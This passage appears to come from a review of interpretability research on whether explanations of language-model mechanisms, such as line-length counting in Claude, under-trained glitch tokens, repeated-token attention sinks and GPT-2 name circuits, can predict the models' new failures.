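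The claim that models "know" the count is therefore true only in a limited sense. A trained probe can extract information about the count from their vectors, and some of that information survives when the answer is wrong. There is much weaker evidence that the models form a finished answer which a late component then blocks. Averaging out the layer-26 block in Llama-3.2-3B comes closest to showing this, but the test used only one repeated word and six list lengths. In the other models, removing or reversing a late component mostly replaced one set of errors with another.

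Newer models make fewer of these errors on short lists, but they still miscount longer ones. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 counted lists of up to 20 items with 96% accuracy at 4 billion parameters and 100% at 9 billion, whereas Qwen 2.5 32B had failed on eleven common words. Dai and Fan tested 205 models on identical items, and the median model stopped giving exact counts at about 50 items. Claude Fable 5 gave exact counts up to 317, and no model whose limit they could measure exceeded 627.

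Errors on these long rows look different from a fixed answer of 8 or 14. When Gemini 3.7 Flash passed its limit, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. Errors of 100 remained common when Dai and Fan asked for the answer in words or as separate digits, so the model was probably not just dropping a digit as it wrote the final number. It may have made the slip in the reasoning it does before answering. A late block that favours one number would not produce these errors, because the last two digits of the answers are correct.

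## Tests of whether a mechanism predicts new failures

To test whether an explanation predicts new failures, researchers first work out a mechanism, then use it to predict which inputs the model will fail on, and only then run the model on those inputs. The model should handle most similar inputs correctly, since otherwise a correct prediction could easily be luck.

Most of the evidence on decimals and counting comes from fitting or repairing known errors, which does not guarantee success on new ones. Sandoval's decimal repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11, and Ait Hou and colleagues could not predict which models their late-layer repair would help.

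Researchers can also predict failures without knowing any mechanism, as McCoy and colleagues did using the probability of the right answer. Looking inside a model should allow more specific predictions, perhaps about individual inputs.

### How Claude tracks the length of a line

The most detailed attempt concerns a task that language models do well. Old emails, source code and many other texts have line breaks at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a model has to track how many characters are on the current line, although it receives only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The researchers work at Anthropic, so they had access to the model's internal vectors.

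The researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones between words, keeping each line within a chosen width of 15 to 150 characters. Claude usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line. In the example they studied most closely, the limit was 50 characters and the current line had 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more, counting the space and full stop, so the model should predict a line break.

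The calculation starts with the embeddings, which contain information about each token's length. Attention heads in the first layer then estimate the number of characters since the last line break. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends to that break, and after that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. The share of attention that goes to the break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens are on the line. The head in effect multiplies the number of tokens by four, the average token length, and adjusts the result if the recent tokens are unusually long or short.

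Different heads cover different ranges, and heads in the second layer refine the total. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%. The count is still approximate, and probes trained on the vectors at this stage were typically off by about five characters.

As the count rises from 1 to 150, the vector that represents it moves along a twisting curve in about six dimensions. The curve leaves more room between neighbouring counts than a straight line of reasonable length would, so they are easier to tell apart. It also lets the network compare two counts by rotating one curve to line up with another.

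Other attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, make this comparison. The vector at each line break records the width of the line just ended. A boundary head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. If the offset is five, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50. When the two line up, the head attends strongly to the earlier line break, which indicates that the end of the line is near. Several heads with different offsets together give a good estimate of how many characters are left.

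Near the end of the network, the model combines this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write. The two numbers vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from those where it does not. In the example, eight characters are left and the word needs ten, so it does not fit.

Interventions support this account. Removing the dimensions that hold the character count substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count with the average vector for a different count changed whether the model ended the line.

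### Two characters that disrupt the count

To find an input that would break this mechanism, Gurnee and colleagues looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one instead attended to the characters "@@". These characters appear in records of code changes from the software tool Git, where it can make sense to start counting somewhere other than the beginning of the line.

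Starting the count at @@ would be a mistake in ordinary prose, so the researchers inserted @@ into the "aluminum" example without changing the line lengths. As they had predicted, the heads now attended to @@ as well as to the line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted the new line.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places, to check whether any odd insertion would disrupt the line break prediction. Most pairs only moderately changed the line break's original probability of 79%, and it usually remained the most likely token. The paper lists seven pairs that caused substantial disruption, including @@, >> and }}, most of them apparently related to programming. If the list is complete, about 4% of the pairs tested were this disruptive. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to affect the prediction more.

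The success with @@ was therefore unlikely to be pure luck. But someone who knew nothing about attention heads might have guessed that programming symbols would confuse the model and found one of the seven pairs that way.

A more specific prediction is that the model should judge a line's length by the part after @@. If one line has 40 characters, 15 of them after @@, and another has 20, the model should wrongly call the first line shorter. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to compare lines directly, inserting @@ misled it, whichever order the options came in. But when the part after @@ was longer than the whole other line, Claude correctly chose the other line as the shorter one. General confusion caused by strange symbols would not easily explain this pattern.

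The evidence is narrow. Much of it comes from a single prompt. The researchers predicted one disruptive pair but found the others by trial. They also chose a task that Claude does well, because they expect such tasks to have clearer mechanisms. A small model that counts letters at close to chance may have no comparably clear mechanism. Claude's mechanism also wouldn't help count the r's in "strawberry", since an error of five characters matters little in a long line but would make it impossible to count three letters.

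### The same curve in open models

Two groups have since looked for the mechanism in openly available models. In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested how well several families of models predicted the line breaks. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% of them correctly, while the largest GPT-2 model, about four times its size, predicted 19.7%. The researchers suggest that the difference depends on how much text with such formatting each model saw in training.

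In the models that did well, linear probes could usually recover the count, and the average vectors for successive counts again formed a spiral. The count was easiest to read at layer 5 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 11 in Gemma-2-9B, later than in Claude. In both models, the spiral made one full turn about every 155 characters, close to the length of the test lines, so part of its shape may come from the choice of text. T-Tech did not change anything inside the models, so these results are correlations.

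In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) removed the three main directions of the spiral in Llama-3.1-8B, which greatly increased its line-break errors. Removing three random directions had almost no effect. They then trained the model to bring its internal vectors closer to a perfect spiral, without training it on where the breaks belonged. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct breaks reduced it to 4.6.

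When Todd and colleagues copied the improved spiral into the original model, the average error fell only to 12.9. Training had evidently changed something else that affected the errors more than the spiral did.

The same pattern appeared with questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The original model was always right when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but it answered only 36.3% of questions correctly when they reached up to 95 months ahead. Training the internal code for the numbers raised this to 73.3%, but copying the improved code into the original model gave only 37.3%. So a repair designed around a mechanism can succeed for reasons the mechanism does not explain.

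The main experiments in both studies leave out the @@ test. They support the claim that open models count characters in a similar way, but do not show whether the same symbols disrupt their counting.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) makes a broader test possible. It describes a similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that compares the current position with a target length. The model uses this mechanism for several tasks, such as writing a sentence with a fixed number of words. If these tasks share a mechanism, an input that disrupts it in one task should cause errors in the others.

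Predicting how a different model will behave is harder. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of which findings about mechanisms carry over from one model to another.

### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

A much simpler mechanism makes thousands of predictions that researchers can check. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, often using different text, so a string that is common in the tokenizer's text can get its own token but hardly ever appear in the model's training data. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which has a token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Repeating such a string is a trivial task, but a model asked to do it may write something unrelated.

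Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used models' weights to predict which tokens would cause this failure. In many models, a token's input embedding changes during training for only two reasons. Text containing the token adjusts it, and a standard procedure called weight decay shrinks it slightly at every step. If the token never appears, only the shrinking is left. Suppose weight decay removes 0.001% of the vector's length per step. After 500,000 steps, the fraction left is

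(1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

or 0.7% of the original length. An embedding close to zero is therefore a sign that the model has rarely or never seen the token.

Models that use the same vectors for input and output need a different test. Each training step lowers the scores of tokens that are not the right answer, which pushes the vectors of tokens that are never right in a common direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the vectors of tokens known to be unused and looked for other tokens whose vectors pointed the same way.

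"Fishing for Magikarp" tested the 2% of tokens in each model that looked most likely to be under-trained, with prompts that would make a model repeat an ordinary token. It counted a failure as confirmed if the model gave the token a probability below 1% on every prompt.

| Model | Tokens tested | Failures confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
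| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 637 | 53 | 8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 | 7% |
| Pythia 6.7B | 993 | 14 | 1% |

The researchers always tested 2% of the vocabulary, so a low share may mean that the model had missed few tokens in training rather than that the method worked badly. Pythia should have few such tokens because its tokenizer comes from the same text collection as its training data.

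A better measure is how often the method missed a failure. For OLMo, Land and Bartolo ran the test on 49,575 tokens instead of only the suspicious ones. The model failed on 191, and 175 of these were among the 993 tokens that the method had selected. (The paper's table gives 178.) The failure rate was about 18% for the selected tokens, more than 500 times the 0.03% rate for the rest. The measurements from OLMo's weights also closely tracked how often each token appeared in its training text, which is public.

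Some predictions carried over to closed models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use a tokenizer that several open models have adopted, so Land and Bartolo already had a list of tokens likely to cause failures. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. For Claude 2.1, Land and Bartolo looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones, which are likely to be leftovers from building the vocabulary, and confirmed that the model mishandled some of them. None of these caused problems in Claude 3, which appears to have a different tokenizer.

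Models that share a vocabulary can fail on different tokens. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer, and both failed to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", but it was not among the confirmed failures for GPT-2. Land and Bartolo think the two newer models fail on more tokens because their training text differs more than GPT-2's from the text used to build the tokenizer.

These predictions pass the test much more clearly than those of any mechanism proposed for the decimal error or for letter counting. They require very little knowledge of how the network calculates its answers. The explanation covers why a token's vector is not useful, but not how later layers turn that vector into a particular wrong word. It applies only to rare tokens, so it cannot explain mistakes about familiar words and numbers.

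### Repeating one word many times

Models can fail to copy ordinary words too. When told to keep repeating a single word, some eventually switch to unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, trace this to the first token's role as an *attention sink*. Later tokens typically give it a large share of their attention, even if its content is irrelevant. This seems to give attention heads somewhere harmless to attend when they have nothing useful to copy.

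The network must detect which token comes first. In Llama 2, heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it can attend only to itself, and this gives its vector a recognisable mark. In the next layer, a few neurons respond to the mark by adding a very large vector, which attracts attention in later layers.

A long run of one word can produce the same mark. Because attention heads average their inputs, a thousand copies of a word give almost the same output as one. Yona and colleagues prove that this difference vanishes as the run grows. The repeated words then become attention sinks too, which disrupts the model's processing. Ablating the neurons responsible for the large vectors greatly reduced them.

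The mechanism also implies that the failure does not require exact repetition. In Llama 2, certain heads in the first layer handle particular groups of tokens, so different tokens from one group should produce the same mark. Yona and colleagues tried such inputs and found the unusually large vectors they expected, but they did not measure how often the inputs made the model write the wrong thing. The evidence is therefore stronger for the predicted internal effect than for the predicted failure.

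The explanation also does not account for some differences between words and between models. Repeating certain words did not create attention sinks in Llama 2, and the number of repetitions needed ranged from 450 in a Llama 1 model to 4,000 in a Llama 3 model. The grouping of tokens by head was specific to Llama 2. A more complete account would predict which words cause the failure in each model, and after how many repetitions.

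The researchers also tested a repair that keeps one of the neurons at its normal level for every token after the first. It prevented the failure in their examples and changed the models' scores on five standard tests by less than two percentage points.

### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

One test of a proposed circuit is whether it reproduces the model's known errors. This is less demanding than predicting new failures, but *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that many circuits fail it.

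The main task is to complete sentences such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the right answer is Sara. The test compared only GPT-2 small's scores for the two names, so an error always means that the model gave the repeated name a higher score. This happened in 884 of 100,000 sentences.

The name task is one of the most closely studied in mechanistic interpretability. Kevin Wang and others identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for it by hand. Some of these heads copy a name to the end of the sentence, and others stop them from copying the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues compared this circuit with three found by automated methods. They ran each circuit while replacing the outputs of components outside it with averages.

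The table shows how often each circuit chose the same name as the full model. The last column includes only correct answers that GPT-2 preferred by about as narrow a margin as its errors.

| Circuit | All right answers | Errors | Narrow right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% |

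Tossing a coin to choose between the two possible answers would reproduce half of GPT-2's errors. The circuits reproduce fewer because they usually give the right answer when GPT-2 gives the wrong one. Errors are so rare that this barely affects overall agreement. The circuit found by hand misses most of the errors, yet it chooses the same name as GPT-2 in almost 99% of all sentences.

A circuit can explain a model's correct answers without explaining its errors, because researchers keep the components that matter in typical sentences and average out the rest. Suppose a circuit always gives the right name a lead of 1.0 over the wrong one, and the rest of the network changes this lead by an amount that varies between sentences but averages zero. In one sentence the change is −1.3, so the full model chooses the wrong name by 0.3. Replacing the rest of the network with its average removes the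 change that caused the error, so the circuit gives the right answer.

The automated methods tried to match GPT-2's output probabilities rather than to find the right answers, but the circuits they found still often failed to reproduce its errors. In a follow-up experiment with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave the errors half of the total weight. The circuits then reproduced 37.0% of the errors instead of 9.3%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

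The rarity of errors does not fully explain why a circuit may match a smaller share of a model's errors than of its right answers. Gemma 2 2B was wrong on 38% of the multiple-choice science questions that researchers used to find a circuit, yet one small circuit matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its errors.

### How much near-ties explain

Errors may be harder to reproduce because they tend to be close decisions. A disturbance of 0.2 in the scores is enough to change the answer if the wrong name leads by 0.1, but not if the right name leads by 3. Replacing most of a network with averages disturbs the scores, so a circuit could fail to reproduce many errors without omitting any particular cause.

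Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing errors with correct answers that the model chose by almost the same margin. If close decisions explained the whole gap, the circuits should match these correct answers about as rarely as they match errors. On the name task, the circuits matched 82% to 95% of these correct answers. Close decisions explain part of the gap for EAP-IG but little of it for the other circuits.

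Circuits often reproduce errors poorly, but they do better on some other tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, one circuit matched 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of errors. It matched only 46.7% of the right answers where the model's decision was similarly close, so it was unreliable on close decisions whether the model was right or wrong. On a task of completing code documentation, a circuit matched 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of right answers.

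### Restoring the missing components

Zhang and colleagues then tried to find what the hand-made circuit had left out. They restored the outputs of more heads at particular positions in the sentence, choosing additions that reproduced more of GPT-2's errors without losing many right answers. After making 63 additions, they stopped changing the circuit and tested it on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which GPT-2 got wrong.

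The extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, compared with 14.2% for the original. Its agreement on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Adding a constant preference for the repeated name reproduced 20.4%, so the improvement did not come simply from making the circuit choose that name more often.

The restored heads may also explain why GPT-2 fails on particular sentences. Information about the object, such as "bone", can alter the signal that normally keeps the model from copying the repeated name. When the researchers replaced this information with what the heads would have copied if the object had been "snack", the circuit gave the right answer for 107 of the 137 errors that the additions had newly reproduced. In some sentences, restored heads in the first layer also changed how the model represented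 the right name, which made later heads less likely to copy it.

Because the 26,000 sentences were new, one can treat the extended circuit's answers as forecasts of GPT-2's behaviour. Based on the reported percentages, the extended circuit chose the wrong name in about 445 sentences. GPT-2 was also wrong in 169 of these, or 38%. GPT-2 was wrong in about 16% of the sentences that the original circuit got wrong, and it would be wrong in under 1% of sentences chosen at random.

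The circuit can therefore forecast many errors, but only by running a large part of GPT-2, and running the whole model would be simpler. A more useful forecast would identify difficult sentences in advance, for example from a list of objects that tend to cause errors. The experiment with "snack" changed information inside the circuit. Changing the object in new sentences and running GPT-2 on them would test more directly whether this explanation predicts failures.

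Researchers could apply the same approach to decimals. They would keep the layer-10 attention heads and the Bible-verse neurons, replace the activations in the rest of Llama with their averages, and compare the reduced network's answers with the full model's on many pairs of numbers. If the reduced network chose 9.11 but made different mistakes from Llama on other pairs, the heads and neurons it kept would not explain Llama's errors.

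### Predicting behaviour without finding its cause

Researchers can sometimes predict new behaviour from a model's internals without knowing what causes that behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. In training, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every invalid string had unequal numbers. A model could therefore succeed by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting. A string such as ")(" would reveal which rule the model had learned, because it has equal numbers but is wrongly nested. The training data contained no such strings.

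All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar kinds of strings, but they behaved differently on the new ones. Some counted brackets and others checked the nesting. A few judged the new strings by their first bracket alone, a rule that could not have produced such high accuracy on the familiar strings.

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Models with such heads usually checked the nesting on new strings. But when the researchers ablated the heads, they found that some had made the models less likely to follow the nesting rule. The heads indicated which rule a model had learned, even when they did not help carry it out.

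Such a sign can help someone choose a reliable model, but it does not show how to repair an unreliable one. It may also be hard to find in a commercial chatbot. Li and colleagues could compare hundreds of small models trained for the same task, but companies do not train hundreds of comparable versions of a large model.

Li and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Jing Huang and others found that features that causally affected a model's behavior on familiar inputs predicted its errors on unfamiliar ones better than features that did not. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless describes detecting failures on unfamiliar data as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods.

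A component's role can change with the input. In Li and colleagues' bracket models, the effect of ablating a head on familiar strings was only weakly related to the effect on new ones. Researchers who identify an important component on familiar questions therefore have to test it again on the unfamiliar questions where they want to predict failures.
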